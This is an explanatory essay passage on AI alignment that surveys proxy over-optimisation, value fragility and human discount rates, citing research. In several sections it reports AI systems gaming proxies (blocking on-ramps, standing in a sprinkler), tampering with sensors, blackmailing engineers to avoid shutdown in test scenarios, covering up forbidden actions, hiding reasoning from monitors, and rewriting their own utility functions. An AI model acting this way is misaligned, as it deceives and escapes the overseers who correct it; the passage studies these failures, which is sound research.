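The other remedy is for people to review the work at regular intervals and update the proxy. This doesn't help if the AI may ruin an omitted attribute for a trivial gain in the proxy, because people would then have to switch the AI off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the AI wastes nothing and reduces an omitted attribute only as far as the gain requires. If the proxy includes the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require, small increases in the proxy also make people better off.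 People then have to review the work often enough to notice when this stops being true. In the example of the cure, a year of further work at the start raises the chance of success by about 4 percentage points, which is worth 0.04, while the delay loses people 0.02. By year seven the gain has also fallen to 0.02, and people should tell the AI to deliver.

A late review does more lasting harm when the omitted attribute is time, because an AI can't recover the years it has already used, whereas a recommendation system can restore diverse content after a mistake. If people first check on the cure in year twenty, the best they can do is take it immediately, when it is worth 0.55 to them, down from 0.66 in year seven.

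## Whether a near match to human values is good enough

The AI in the last example was right about everything except that people wanted the cure soon, and it never delivered the cure. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* makes the much broader claim that a future which doesn't inherit human values in detail will contain "almost nothing of worth". Yudkowsky imagines a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. Another mind seeks the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels as if it is making discoveries and helping friends while doing neither.

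According to Yudkowsky, intelligence alone wouldn't give an agent a sense of boredom. A capable agent would explore for as long as exploring was useful, then repeatedly use the best option it had found. Humans want novelty for its own sake only because evolution happened to produce that desire. Yudkowsky claims that there is more than one value whose loss alone would ruin the future, but not that this is true of every value.

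Yudkowsky and Nate Soares return to the example in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect a much worse match than an AI that lacks only a love of novelty, because engineers skilled enough to build that AI could almost surely keep it from acting until they had finished. An AI might instead develop drives resembling curiosity and conservationism, and people might call it partly aligned. Once far more capable, it might preserve only a version of humanity edited to its taste, much as people might remove deadly mosquitoes from nature. They also warn that an AI that behaves well 95 percent of the time need not share 95 percent of human values, since it could have many other reasons to behave well.

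### Omitting a value and misjudging it

The mind Yudkowsky imagines lacks boredom entirely. Grace (2022) objects in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that this example is weak evidence about smaller errors, which seem more likely when an AI learns from a lot of data.

In a simple model, the value of an outcome is the product of ten goods, each raised to the power 0.1, and an AI divides a fixed budget among them. The best plan spends a tenth on each. If the AI's proxy for this value omits one good, the AI spends nothing on it and the value of the outcome is zero. If the proxy gives that good half its proper weight, the AI spends 5.3 percent of the budget on it, and people lose only 1.8 percent of the value. Even at a hundredth of the proper weight, they lose 30 percent. Value in this model is fragile in Yudkowsky's sense, since omitting one good destroys all of it, but also robust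 in Grace's sense, since underweighting a good destroys only part of it.

Grace compares values with faces. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, but leaving out the nose is a mistake a child makes when drawing from memory. Someone writing down human values from memory could similarly leave out boredom. Neural networks trained on photographs rarely make such mistakes. Almost none of the faces on a website of generated portraits look malformed, although Grace once saw one made of neon green goo. Grace thinks an AI might act on Grace's values better than Grace does if it learned them as well as networks learn faces.

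Human values also differ from person to person, and one person could reach different conclusions depending on how their reflection happened to go, so Grace describes human values as a region rather than a point. Leaving the future to an AI whose values fell inside that region would be no worse, on average, than leaving it to some other human. But nobody knows how close an AI's values need to be to human ones. Grace also concedes that an AI might learn to hide its real goals during training, in which case those goals could be almost anything.

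In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) asks whether to trust what Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus would want after learning more and thinking longer, or what a median human would want. He calls it "a pretty close call" and would probably pick Claude, but he remains very worried about future models. This is one researcher's judgement, and nobody has a way to measure either side of the comparison.

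### Errors where the AI will search

Two alignment researchers who replied to Grace in 2022 agreed that a utility function can safely be slightly wrong about every outcome, as the 2ε bound implies. They expect a different kind of error, in which the function is nearly perfect in situations people understand and completely wrong in some others. For example, an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check its work, so that everything looks fine. People who rate what they see would rate this highly. More ratings wouldn't help, because they don't distinguish a good result from one that only looks good.

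They also think the comparison with faces fails for an AI that has to outperform people. A network can produce a realistic face by imitating examples. To do better than every example, an AI has to search for whatever scores highest, and the image that a face detector scores highest is not a face.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) studied how a good proxy fails under this kind of search. For each of five tasks, they started with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and a proxy reward that correlated with the true reward in the situations the base policy encountered. They then trained a new policy to maximise the proxy.

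In a traffic simulation, the true reward rose as total commuting time fell, and the proxy was average speed. The new policy made self-driving cars block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. In a pandemic simulation, the proxy left out the political damage some decisions would cause. In a diabetes simulation, the proxy gave priority to saving money on insulin, while the true reward measured the patient's health. In a small grid world, a robot earned proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appeared to it to be watered.

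The remaining task was to train a chatbot with a reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one in place of people's true preferences. This setup followed a 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues on over-optimisation, which means optimising a proxy so much that the true result gets worse.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

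| Task | Base policy | Trained on proxy | Trained on proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Maximising the proxy alone was worse than keeping the base policy in all five tasks. The researchers found that enough training could exploit the larger reward model too, so they didn't train the chatbot on it for comparison.

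The penalty discourages the new policy from reaching situations and taking actions that were rare under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove why this helps. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and measure each reward's gain over the base policy in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r

Here χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. If the new policy spends all its time on things that took up half of the base policy's time, in the same proportions as before, χ² is 1. With a correlation of 0.9, the true reward is then certain to improve once the proxy gain exceeds 0.44 standard deviations. If those things took up only 1 percent of the base policy's time, χ² is 99, and the proxy gain must exceed 4.3 standard deviations to guarantee an improvement at the same correlation. The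 theorem gives no guarantee if the new policy does something the base policy never did.

The type of penalty also mattered. Developers of language models commonly penalise unusual actions, regardless of where they lead. In the diabetes simulation, this kind of penalty brought no improvement over the base policy. Giving slightly less insulin at each step looks ordinary, but over time it can move the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

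Staying close to the base policy can also rule out most of the possible improvement. The penalised policy achieved about 85 percent of the gain from training on the true reward in the traffic and diabetes tasks, but only 11 percent in the pandemic task. The table also shows results for the best of several penalty strengths, and identifying it required the true reward, which designers usually can't measure.

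### How much optimisation a task needs

Grace doubts that useful AI systems have to search so hard. Exact utility maximisation requires too much computation for any real system, and a system can achieve goals without coming close to it. Grace imagines a household robot that follows a huge number of rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It could tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to tidy. If strict maximisation of a slightly wrong goal leads to disaster, it should also cause smaller problems along the way, so customers would have a reason to prefer systems that maximise less strictly.

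The two researchers replied that this depends on the task. An AI can drive a car to a destination without inventing anything. But to reliably do something that all of humanity has so far failed to do, an AI must find a new way, and many new ways involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. Curing a disease that medicine has been unable to cure may be such a task.

They also disagree about time. Like the people who proposed making AI impatient, Grace thinks short-term goals give an agent little reason to transform the world. The two researchers reply that people have goals stretching over a century and will want AI to pursue them. Even goals a few years away would make an AI dangerous if it could take over the world within a year.

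### Whether trained values carry over

Experiments show that training a language model to behave well in one kind of situation can leave its behavior in others unchanged. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on a failure Anthropic had found in its Claude models. In fictional scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of these tests on average.

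The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI behaved well, which reduced its rate of misbehaviour only to 15 percent. The rate fell to 3 percent when the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for its choice, and to about 1 percent with almost three times as much of this text. But training directly on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, so it made the problem harder to detect without removing much of it.

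Kutasov and colleagues then trained a model on examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. This reduced the misbehaviour rate as much as the larger set of test-like scenarios had, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The advice-trained model also did best on an overall measure of misbehaviour in a separate, older audit. The improvement depended on the quality of the answers, which Claude had rewritten to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent.

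Training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, reducing the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent in one experiment. The gains lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model reverts to behavior it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

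*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports further success with AI agents that devised training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't trained against, in audits lasting several turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic cautions that such audits are only stand-ins for real-world misbehaviour, and that the researchers did not test whether the gains persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

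Lindsey (2026) is less hopeful overall in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Grace's comparison with faces therefore holds for some training methods but not for others that look just as sensible. Good behaviour in new test scenarios also doesn't show how good the result would be if a much more capable model searched for the outcome that the same values ranked highest.

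### Finding and correcting mistakes

A poor match does less harm if people can repair it. Yudkowsky and Soares consider being able to repair it more important than giving an AI the right values at the start. They want an AI that lets people modify it when they discover an error, even if the change will greatly alter what it does. But an AI usually fulfills its current goals less well if people change them, so they expect it to be hard to keep AI open to modification as it becomes more capable.

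Yudkowsky and Soares believe designers could in principle make an AI pursue whatever people are trying to achieve, or would try to achieve if they were wiser. Designers then wouldn't have to list every human desire and fix its weight forever. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't think current training methods can produce such an AI.

The researchers who replied to Grace think that building, testing and repairing AI systems will probably stop working before it is safe to hand alignment research over to AI. Errors that look good to people can pass every test until the AI is too powerful to correct. Another participant was more hopeful because people will gain experience in controlling AI and may be able to use some systems to keep others in check, though people would still have to notice the errors.

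Lindsey reports that AI systems have attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Developers found and investigated these incidents, but reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to find problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is therefore putting more effort into methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

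### When human values are only part of what an AI wants

An AI might care about people only a little, among many other things. How much people would get depends on whether its other goals have diminishing returns. Suppose an AI gives human flourishing one millionth of the total weight in its utility function. If every goal's value rises with the logarithm of the resources spent on it, the AI spends a millionth of its resources on people, which could support a great many of them if it controls many galaxies. If returns don't diminish, the AI spends everything on whatever yields the most utility per unit of resources, and people probably get nothing.

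Soares doubts that an AI would satisfy its other goals and have resources left for ours. In a parable in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a character points out that humanity would treat a being that values only titanium cubes the same way. We would keep turning galaxies into happy civilisations and never set one aside for cubes.

*On the fragility of values* describes a case in which adding another utility function to human values is harmless. Let U be a complete and correct account of human values and W some other utility function, and suppose W always lies between 0 and 1. An AI that maximises U + W can never gain more than 1 unit of W, so it never gives up more than 1 unit of U. If 1 unit of U is a small amount by human standards, the outcome is good. The post concludes that values are robust once someone has specified them fully, and that the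 danger lies in specifying them.

Yudkowsky and Soares similarly distinguish between giving an AI some human values and giving it all of them at a low weight. An AI that cared slightly about "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish, including a wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes. The AI's other preferences could further distort its concern for what people want.

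A participant in a discussion of *On the fragility of values* noted that a value can survive without anyone aiming for it, just as the modern economy produces plenty of carbon dioxide as a side effect. Yudkowsky and Soares respond to this kind of hope by arguing that flourishing people are not the most efficient solution to the overwhelming majority of problems.

Whether a small share is enough also depends on how people value resources. Someone who mainly wants everyone alive today to have a good life might be content with one well-run planet. Yudkowsky and Soares would consider that outcome a tragedy on a cosmic scale, because they want to see the stars filled with life and laughter.

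### When there is no single function to match

Both sides so far have assumed that an AI's utility function can be near to or far from what people want. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, question whether human preferences form a utility function at all. For example, someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy where they are at severe risk of poverty and moving to a rich country without political freedom. They may have no preference between the two, in the same sense that Thornley's agent has none between lives of different lengths. Tan and colleagues therefore conclude that a utility function can only approximate human preferences. An AI that maximised such a function might push people towards one option before they had made up their minds.

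People's preferences also change as they learn, adapt to their circumstances, and sometimes deliberately take up a way of life in order to value new things. If someone changes their mind because they have learned more, an AI could try to satisfy the preferences they would have with full information. This doesn't help when a person's values change without them learning more. Serving only their current preferences might give the AI a reason to influence their later ones, while combining the preferences of their past, present and future selves requires choosing how much weight to give each. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people partly form their preferences while interacting with AI. An AI that judges its success by whether people's stated preferences are satisfied can succeed by changing what they want.

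Tan and colleagues accept utility functions for some uses. In a narrow task such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people usually know how to weigh cost against quality or time against comfort, and a reward function can represent these trade-offs well enough. But a single AI that maximises rewards across many tasks has a reason to persuade users to ask for things that are easier to provide. One remedy extends Thornley's idea for shutdown by having the AI hold preferences within each task but none about which tasks people give it, though nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

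Tan and colleagues propose aligning general-purpose assistants with standards for their role, agreed on by the people they affect, instead of with preferences. This avoids the need to find one correct utility function, but people still have to agree on the standards, and the AI still has to learn them. An AI could meet the standards in tests and violate them elsewhere, as some models that Kutasov and colleagues trained did with ethical dilemmas.

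Some mistakes are clear even when no single utility function describes what people want. In the earlier example, an AI could keep improving a cure before delivering it, and people lost 0.02 for each year of delay. Suppose they have no settled view of that loss and would accept any figure from 0.01 to 0.04. The best delivery date is then anywhere from now to about year 14. People don't prefer any one of those years, so the AI can't be wrong about which they prefer. But waiting from year 14 to year 37 raises the chance of success by only 0.09, and people lose at least 0.23, so delivering the cure in year 37 is a mistake at every figure they would accept.

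## Human impatience and whether an AI should share it

The people in the last example would accept any figure from 0.01 to 0.04 for each year of delay. Measurements of human impatience vary far more than that. In the experiments that Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue reviewed in 2002, estimated discount rates ran from −6 percent a year (a preference for waiting) to infinity. A 2022 meta-analysis by Matousek, Havranek and Irsova estimated an average of 33 percent a year, after correcting for researchers' tendency not to publish implausible results. At that rate, a cure in ten years is worth about 6 percent of a cure today.

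Designers who want an AI to be as impatient as people have to decide which people to match, and in which situations. They also have to decide how much of that impatience comes from people's values and how much from risk, need or poor forecasts.

### How much the estimates vary

In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked one group of people how much money they would want in a month, a year and ten years in place of $15 now. Their median answers were $20, $50 and $100, which correspond to continuously compounded discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent a year.

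Part of the spread in estimated discount rates comes from how researchers measure them. In many calculations, they mistake a flattening utility function for impatience. One laboratory experiment avoided this by offering different chances of the same prize at different dates, and found an average rate of 12.2 percent a year. A second method, which estimated the same people's attitudes to risk and delay together, gave 14.1 percent.

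In a study published in 2022, Ruggeri and colleagues surveyed 13,629 people in 61 countries and found similar departures from exponential discounting across the whole sample. People with low incomes did not choose very differently from others, but people's choices were correlated with their country's inequality and general financial circumstances.

Most experiments ask each person only once, so they can't show whether people change their minds as a reward draws near. Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012), in *Four days later in Cincinnati*, asked people to choose between a smaller, earlier sum and a larger, later one several weeks ahead, and again just before the earlier payment. If people always discount hyperbolically from the present, more of them should switch to the smaller sum than away from it. People switched in both directions equally often. An AI that used the hyperbolic curve to predict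 their second choices would have wrongly expected them to grow more impatient.

People may be more tempted to put off work than to take money early. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks. They chose either two days ahead or when the work was about to start. They gave extra weight to the present, and this present bias was far greater when the consequences of their choice were certain. Some of the apparent preference for the present may therefore be a preference for certainty.

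Researchers also disagree about how well measured discount rates predict behaviour outside the laboratory. Tannira and Bettencourt describe the rates as poorly identified and only weakly predictive. Other economists point out that choices between sums of money predict people's savings, exercise and investment in education. A measure can predict such behaviour without isolating pure time preference, because doubts about the future and a shortage of cash also affect how much a person saves.

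### Impatience from poor forecasts

Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, show that a person with no time preference at all can choose like a hyperbolic discounter. The person doesn't know how good a future event will be and has to imagine it. The imagined value s is right on average but noisy, and the noise grows with the delay. A sensible forecaster therefore moves the estimate towards μ, the average value of events of that kind:

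estimate = μ + D(t)·(s − μ)

If the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay t, then

D(t) = 1/(1 + αt)

Here α is the variance that each period of delay adds to the noise, divided by the variance of the true values. When μ is zero, the average estimate is the true value multiplied by D(t), which is the hyperbolic discounting formula with α in place of k.

Suppose a person with α = 0.1 chooses between a reward worth 100 in five years and one worth 120 in ten years. The person's estimates of their values average 66.7 and 60, so the person takes the earlier one. If both rewards are twenty years further away, the estimates average 28.6 and 30, so the person prefers the later one. The preference reverses as the dates approach, although the person has always cared equally about every year.

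The model also predicts that people look more patient when they know the subject, have time to think or are better at imagining the future, and less patient when they are distracted. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which monkeys discounted rewards at 10 percent per second in an abstract task on a screen, but hardly at all in a foraging task with the same timing. They also cite a programme that reduced early retirement by four percentage points by explaining the advantages of claiming US Social Security benefits later.

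Poor forecasting can't be the whole explanation. People in this model don't want to restrict their later choices, because they expect to make those choices with better information. But Ashraf, Karlan and Yin reported in 2006 that when a bank in the Philippines offered customers an account that locked up their savings, 28 percent opened one, presumably because they expected to be tempted to spend the money.

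The resemblance to discounting also depends on μ, the value of the average event. If μ is 50 and an event is really worth 20, noise raises the average estimate of that event to 35 when D(t) is one half, so delay makes the event look better. Gabaix and Laibson present poor foresight as one mechanism alongside true time preference and present bias.

### Impatience from risk and need

Tannira and Bettencourt trace discounting to impatience itself, the risk of never collecting the reward, and changes in the standard by which people value it, such as inflation. The risk of death alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times lower than those observed in people and animals.

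Uncertainty about a hazard can, however, explain why discount rates fall with delay. Suppose a person thinks a payoff's hazard rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 20 percent a year. The person should discount the first year by about 10 percent but the thirty-first by only about 1 percent, since a payoff that has lasted thirty years almost certainly has the low hazard rate. If the possible rates instead follow an exponential distribution, the average discount function is exactly hyperbolic.

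This person has no reason to change their mind later. If the payoff survives for thirty years, they will have learned that its hazard rate is probably low, and will then discount the next year by about 1 percent, as planned. A hyperbolic curve measured on a single day is therefore compatible with time consistency.

Need can also look like impatience. Tannira and Bettencourt give a formula for someone whose utility depends on how far their consumption exceeds what they need to survive. Suppose two people have no pure time preference, and η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, is 1 for both. The first lives 10 percent above subsistence and needs a return of 22 percent a year before they will save enough for their consumption to grow by 2 percent a year. The second lives at ten times subsistence and needs only 2.2 percent. Standard methods would give the poorer person a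 far higher discount rate, though both care equally about the future.

### Why a better forecaster looks more patient

An AI could have the same utility function as Gabaix and Laibson's forecaster but a tenth of the noise, so that α is 0.01. It would estimate the two rewards at 95.2 and 109.1 on average and wait for the later one, while the person takes the earlier one. The two disagree only about the facts, but someone comparing their choices might conclude that the designers had given the AI the wrong discount rate.

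Even with good forecasts, people have real reasons to hurry, and an AI could easily misjudge them. A patient with a 20 percent chance of dying each year has an 11 percent chance of living to see a cure that arrives in ten years. The AI may be almost certain to still be running then. If it judged the delay by its own chance of survival instead of the patient's, it would treat the delay as nearly harmless. An AI that shares people's utility function should therefore act more patiently than they do when their impatience comes from poor foresight, but with the same urgency when it comes from dangers they really face.

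### Whether to build discounting in

The 2010 exchange about chess computers and the go player was part of a longer argument over what discount rate to give a powerful AI. The defender, who invented the go player, thought that a machine serving people should discount their welfare at the same rate they do. The critic, who had said that chess computers discount, thought that a machine should work out for itself how much weight to give the future.

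One of the defender's arguments is that a machine could threaten people by exploiting a difference between its discount rate and theirs. A machine that discounts human welfare faster than people do could credibly threaten them with a terrible future, since carrying out the threat would hardly matter to it. One that discounts more slowly could threaten to delay what they want now, since it would lose much less from the delay than they would. The critic replied that a machine powerful enough to make such threats would get what it wanted whatever its discount rate, so designers should make it want what people want.

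The defender also said that an AI in the year 2100 should mostly serve the people alive then. It would give some weight to 2110, because those people would care about 2110, and less to 2200, which would get more weight in 2180 and 2190. The defender wanted the AI to learn the discount rate from people instead of having designers fix it permanently, and thought the rate might change as people came to live longer.

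The critic listed several reasons why an agent would favour the near future even if its designer didn't build in that preference. The agent may die or grow old before a reward arrives. It can predict and influence next year less well than tomorrow, and it will have time to prepare for next year later. These reasons all depend on the agent's abilities and circumstances, so a machine that doesn't age, rarely faces destruction and predicts well should discount the future very little. With a fixed discount rate, it would keep neglecting the future after the reasons no longer applied. The critic compared this to telling a weather service's computer not to look three months or more ahead because people seldom do.

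The two positions are closer than they sound. The critic accepted that a machine that aims to give people what they want for themselves will discount their rewards as they prefer, even if its own utility function contains no discounting. For example, it could weight every year equally and still deliver a cure quickly because the patients want it quickly. It would also give patients in 2100 the same consideration as patients today, whereas a machine that discounted the future as today's people do would neglect them.

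Both participants also agreed that designers should leave the instrumental reasons out of the utility function. They disagreed about whether any discounting remains without those reasons. The critic suggested testing this by changing the risk an agent faces and seeing whether its discounting changes. For example, a go player who expects a 5 percent chance of dying each year might take up a safer life. If the player then discounts the future less, the discounting was a response to the danger. If the discounting stays the same, it was probably part of what the player ultimately wants.

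The reply was that this test only shows whether the agent is rational. Suppose a player discounts at 6 percent a year when the hazard rate is 5 percent, and at 2 percent when it is 1 percent. The player has responded correctly to the danger, but 1 percent of pure time preference remains in both cases. The critic then refined the test by predicting the discounting that death, ageing and uncertainty would produce, and counting only the difference from that prediction as a basic preference.

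This version of the test works in principle, but it requires knowing what the agent believes about its risks and how well it forecasts. With people, an unnoticed forecasting error would look like pure time preference. Designers could run the test more cleanly on an AI, since they can vary the danger it faces and control what it knows.

### The case for counting all times equally

The critic said that agents can have any utility function without having to justify it. Many philosophers disagree when it comes to impatience. Henry Sidgwick held that a rational person cares equally about all parts of their life, and John Rawls agreed that a difference in time alone gives no reason to care more or less. Under this view, called temporal neutrality, people can still prefer an earlier good because it is more certain or because they will enjoy it more. Frank Ramsey, after whom the equation for discount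 rates is named, wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible".

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Against Discount Rates* compares discounting to discrimination, which always seems easier to justify to people who don't suffer from it. People alive today wouldn't accept having their lives discounted if earlier generations could still make the decisions. Yudkowsky objects in particular to applying a 5 percent annual rate over a century when deciding how to prevent global catastrophes. At that rate, one death today counts as much as about 130 deaths a hundred years from now.

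Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people who discount the future confuse time with things that tend to go with it. Distant effects are often less certain, and later people may be richer, but in those cases we should discount for uncertainty or wealth directly. Some effects, such as those of buried nuclear waste, don't become less likely or less harmful at a steady rate. He and Tyler Cowen later asked readers to imagine learning on their twenty-first birthday that they would soon die of cancer because Cleopatra had wanted an extra helping of dessert.

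### The case for discounting

The defender in the 2010 exchange answered Yudkowsky by asking whose judgement the discount rate describes. A person in 2007 may care more about a family's clean water in 2008 than in 2009 without believing that the family matters more in 2008. The defender accepted that values shouldn't depend on the date of the decision, so a life one year ahead must have the same value to someone deciding in 2007 as to someone deciding in 2107. Exponential discounting meets this requirement whatever the rate. The argument for a zero rate also requires that a life in one year and a life in 101 years have the same value today, which the defender rejected.

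*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* makes a similar distinction. An event's position in time can mean its distance from now, which changes every day, or its place on a fixed timeline. Suppose an agent's ranking of dated outcomes never changes as the present moves, and stays the same if the present and all the outcomes move by the same number of years. Together these conditions imply stationarity, which leads to exponential discounting. They don't imply a discount rate of zero, because an agent that meets both can still prefer earlier to later. Sidgwick and Rawls rule out this preference as well.

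People might discount later parts of their own lives because they change. Parfit suggested that a person may have less reason to care about a distant future self who shares few of their memories, plans and values. Richard Pettigrew has argued that people may give more weight to the selves they have more in common with. Arif Ahmed objected that the usual form of this argument supports only a kind of discounting that others can exploit. Craig Callender argued in a 2021 article that even non-exponential discounting is often rational. These arguments suggest that an AI managing one person's affairs shouldn't assume that every sign of impatience is a mistake. But they concern one person's future, so they don't show that strangers born later matter less.

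The main argument for discounting between generations is that people alive now would have to sacrifice too much under neutrality. If capital earns a constant return r and pure time preference is zero, the Ramsey equation implies that consumption should grow at the rate r/η, which requires saving a share 1/η of income. If η is 1.5, each generation has to save two thirds of its income. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that no one could reasonably demand this, and that people may favour themselves and those close to them.

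Parfit answered that the objection concerns how much we can ask people to sacrifice, not how much later benefits are worth. We can say that no generation must sacrifice more than a certain amount for its successors, and still count a death in 2100 as much as a death today. A discount rate would also excuse people from preventing disasters in the distant future even when that would require hardly any sacrifice.

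Parfit also distinguished the moral question of whether a community is right to discount later lives, which a majority can get wrong, from the democratic question of whether a government may override that majority. Likewise, an AI could advise people that they were neglecting their descendants and still have no right to act against their decision. Designers who accept temporal neutrality would need a further argument before building an AI that imposes it.

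### Equal treatment and endless time

Discounting also avoids a contradiction that arises if there is no last generation. Suppose every odd-numbered generation has a good life, with a utility of 1, and every even-numbered one has a utility of 0:

1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

Now improve the life of the second generation and leave all the others as they were:

1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

If making someone better off without harming anyone makes the world better, the second world is better. But both worlds contain infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones, so we can turn one into the other by rearranging who gets which life. If it doesn't matter which generation gets which life, the two worlds are equally good. So we can't accept both principles in full.

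A weaker form of equal treatment allows only finitely many generations to trade places. This removes the direct contradiction, but Basu and Mitra proved in 2003 that no utility function over all such endless streams satisfies both this principle and the principle that improvements make things better. Some rankings do satisfy both, but later work by Zame and by Lauwers showed that nobody can explicitly write down one that compares every pair of streams, so designers couldn't program an AI to follow it. The running totals used earlier for the go player satisfy both principles but leave some pairs unranked.

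The defender in the 2010 exchange saw such difficulties as a reason to discount the future. The critic answered that the universe will probably not support life forever, and that an AI could plan for a fixed number of years and increase the number as its predictions improved. If there is a last generation, however distant, an ordinary sum treats all generations equally and ranks every improvement higher.

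Even in an endless world, the contradiction does not support human discount rates, so discounting at 5 percent a year needs another justification. Any rate above zero makes the totals finite if utility has an upper limit, and at 0.1 percent per generation, swapping two neighbouring generations changes their weights by only a thousandth.

### An AI that distrusts its later self

If designers copy human impatience, including its hyperbolic curve, the AI will be time inconsistent. Such an AI knows that its later self will disagree with it, so it can't rely on that later self to carry out its plans. In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019), James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy warn against assuming that a rational AI will be time consistent.

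In the gym membership example, the agent discounts with k = 1, and its full plan is worth 1 to it at the start. If it foresees that it will skip the exercise, it won't buy the membership unless it can also commit itself to exercising. It would give up almost 1 unit of utility to make that commitment, perhaps by arranging a penalty, removing the option of going home or rewriting its own utility function.

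If the agent rewrites its utility function, it will prefer to keep the weights it gives to each future date today. A reward in year t then keeps the weight 1/(1 + t), with t always counted from the day of the change. These fixed weights make the agent time consistent but increasingly patient. It discounts the first year by 50 percent, the year starting ten years after the change by about 8 percent, and the year starting 98 years after it by 1 percent. People who discount hyperbolically from the present would always discount the coming year by 50 percent. Designers who copied human impatience in this way would therefore get an AI that matched people only at the start.

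An exponential discounter has no such reason to change itself. If it wants results soon, becoming more patient would only get it fewer early results. Designers who want to be able to correct an AI should prefer exponential discounting, since whatever prevents an AI's later self from changing a plan may also prevent people from changing it.

A time-consistent AI still has to deal with people who aren't consistent. Suppose someone asks it on Monday to book a gym class and ignore any later request to cancel, then on Friday asks it to cancel. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, people change their minds because they see more clearly what is coming, so the AI should follow Friday's request. If the person is only giving in to temptation, the AI has more reason to follow Monday's. Either kind of person could make the same two requests, so the AI needs to know why the preference changed.

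### People with different discount rates

An AI that serves several people also has to combine their discount rates. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proved that an ordinary reward function can't do this under assumptions that look quite mild:

- Each person's preferences, and the AI's, satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
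- All of them are time consistent.
- If everyone is indifferent between two options, the AI is indifferent too.
- The method works for any preferences people might have, and everyone's preferences make some difference to the result.

The proof uses a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If the AI is indifferent whenever everyone else is, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. Time consistency requires that each utility function, including the AI's, equal a reward now plus a discount factor times the value of what follows. Pitis shows that the AI's discount factor must then equal each person's, which is impossible if two people's factors differ. The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities.

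To illustrate the problem, Pitis describes a procrastinator who wants both to work and to play. The numbers in that example also fit two people who share a household robot. Each day the robot can either entertain Alice or work in the garden for Bob. Alice gets a utility of 0.5 from a day of entertainment and has a discount factor of 0.5 a day, while Bob gets 0.3 from a day of gardening and has a discount factor of 0.9. The robot adds up their utilities.

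| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Entertain Alice forever | 1.00 |
| Work in the garden forever | 3.00 |
| Entertain for one day, then garden forever | 3.20 |
| Entertain for two days, then garden forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to entertain Alice today and start on the garden tomorrow. But if the robot repeats the calculation tomorrow, it gets the same answer, and the same happens every day after that. So it never works in the garden, which is the worst of the four plans. Neither Alice nor Bob procrastinates. The robot does only because it combines their preferences again each day.

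Pitis's remedy is to let the reward depend on the past, by keeping one extra number for each person. In the household, the robot can multiply Alice's weight by 0.5 and Bob's by 0.9 after each day. On the second day, gardening straight away is worth 2.70, and entertaining Alice once more and then gardening is worth 2.68, so the robot keeps to its plan. "Non-Markovian" in the paper's title means the reward no longer depends only on the current situation and action.

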